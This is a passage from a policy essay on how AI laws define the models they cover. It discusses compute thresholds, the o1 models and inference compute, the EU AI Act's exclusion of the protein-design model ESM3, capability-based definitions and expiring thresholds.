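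OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the o1 models to reason before answering. They do better on many tasks when they have more time and computing power for each question. A count of training operations doesn't include this computing power, which is called inference compute.

This is good evidence that a ranking by training compute can differ from a ranking by ability, but not that a dangerous model escaped regulation. Skill at mathematics is not dangerous in itself, and developers have since released far more capable models. The EU's rules might also have handled o1-mini better. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that a developer distils from its own larger model counts as part of the original. If OpenAI made o1-mini this way, any systemic-risk classification of o1 would have applied to it too. The guidelines do not extend this treatment to models that a rival distils without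 the original developer's involvement.

How to count training computation is also open to argument. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's final training run, 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data, and another 2 × 10²⁵ to repeat work after a crash. The total is 7, 9 or 11 × 10²⁵, depending on what counts as training, and only the last figure exceeds the states' threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could count differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another with the same threshold.

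A harder case arises if a company uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a powerful new model with less compute. This becomes more likely as AI systems do more of the research at the leading companies, and the compute threshold would then miss the models that had improved fastest.

### A biology model outside the Act's controls

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A scientist supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's developer should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but conclude that the AI Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

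The main obstacle to classing ESM3 as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act is that it generates proteins rather than language. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. They give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the category, and a model that isn't general-purpose can't be classed as a systemic risk, however dangerous it is. Yet the Act's list of factors for identifying systemic risk mentions biological sequences, so its drafters apparently had such models in mind.

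Compute may be a second obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well above the guidelines' threshold. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version. The smallest has 1.4 billion parameters and the training data contained 771 billion tokens, so by the usual estimate one pass through the data takes about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, and reaching the stated figure would take about 165 passes. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would reach it in fewer than three. The smallest version, the only one anyone can download, therefore probably fails the compute test as well as the language test.

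It is less clear how much danger the Act misses. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that nobody has measured the effect. Other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much risk. The case is stronger evidence that the Act's wording is flawed than that a catastrophe is likely.

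The EU's systemic-risk duties depend on a model's generality, so they leave out some of the models for which a precautionary restriction would be easiest to justify. Restricting a chatbot affects pupils and lawyers as well as biologists, whereas restricting ESM3, a protein model, would affect almost nobody except people who work with proteins, many of whom a supplier could vet. Some of them are developing medicines, so the loss could still be large, but a regulator could at least identify it, as it can when restricting a pesticide or a drug.

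Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "generality" broadly enough to include many different tasks within biology, designate ESM3 individually, and revise its non-binding guidelines. Alternatively, legislators could let officials designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take longer but be more honest, since the reason for regulating ESM3 is its possible use in weapons, not its versatility.

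### Defining the target by what a model can do

A law could avoid both mistakes by describing the danger itself. It might cover any model that gives substantial help towards making a biological weapon, regardless of its size or training data. Such a law would cover ESM3 if it gave that help, and would not cover o1-mini if it didn't.

A law that applies only after a developer discovers a problem gives the developer a reason not to test for one. Suppose a test costs $1 million, and a bad result would bring duties and delays costing $30 million. If the company thinks a bad result has a one in five chance, testing costs it $7 million on average, while not testing costs nothing.

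Legislators can change that calculation by making the test compulsory and punishing companies that skip it. But the duty to test has to apply before anybody knows what the model can do, so a law aimed at dangerous abilities still needs a rough proxy to decide which models to test. The proxy must be something known in advance, such as training compute, the type of training data or the company's spending.

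### When naming a technology is justified

Wang and colleagues would let a law name a technology only as a last resort, and they give nuclear power as an example. A government could make companies pay for radioactive contamination, but only after damage that might be irreversible, so the law has specific rules for nuclear materials and plants.

A law that names no technology can address some dangers of general-purpose models but not others. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race causes the same harm with a chatbot as with a spreadsheet, so a neutral law against discrimination is the right tool. But a rule on effects can do little about a harmful tendency that develops during training, or the publication of weights that nobody can recall, until it is too late, so for these dangers the law has to describe the models it covers.

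A legal definition must be more accurate when its consequences are more severe. Suppose a training-compute threshold covers 30 models, three of them dangerous, and misses a fourth dangerous one. If the law only requires a $2 million test for each covered model, testing the 27 harmless ones costs $54 million, which is tolerable if the tests reveal the three dangerous ones. If the law bans all 30, people needlessly lose 27 useful models. Training compute is therefore an adequate basis for requiring testing and reporting, but officials should need evidence about a model's abilities and how much risk they add before withholding it.

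Covering models that a size threshold misses requires a power to add individual models based on evidence, whatever their size. The EU has such a power for general-purpose models, but the definitions in New York's law contain nothing similar. Specialised models may need a separate threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. This rule named a technology even more specifically than the AI Act does, but it would have covered the largest version of ESM3.

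Any numerical threshold will become outdated, and an agency that can revise it may never do so. Legislators could make each threshold expire, perhaps after two years, unless they vote to renew it. Companies would be less certain about future rules, but elected representatives would have to re-examine what the threshold covers.
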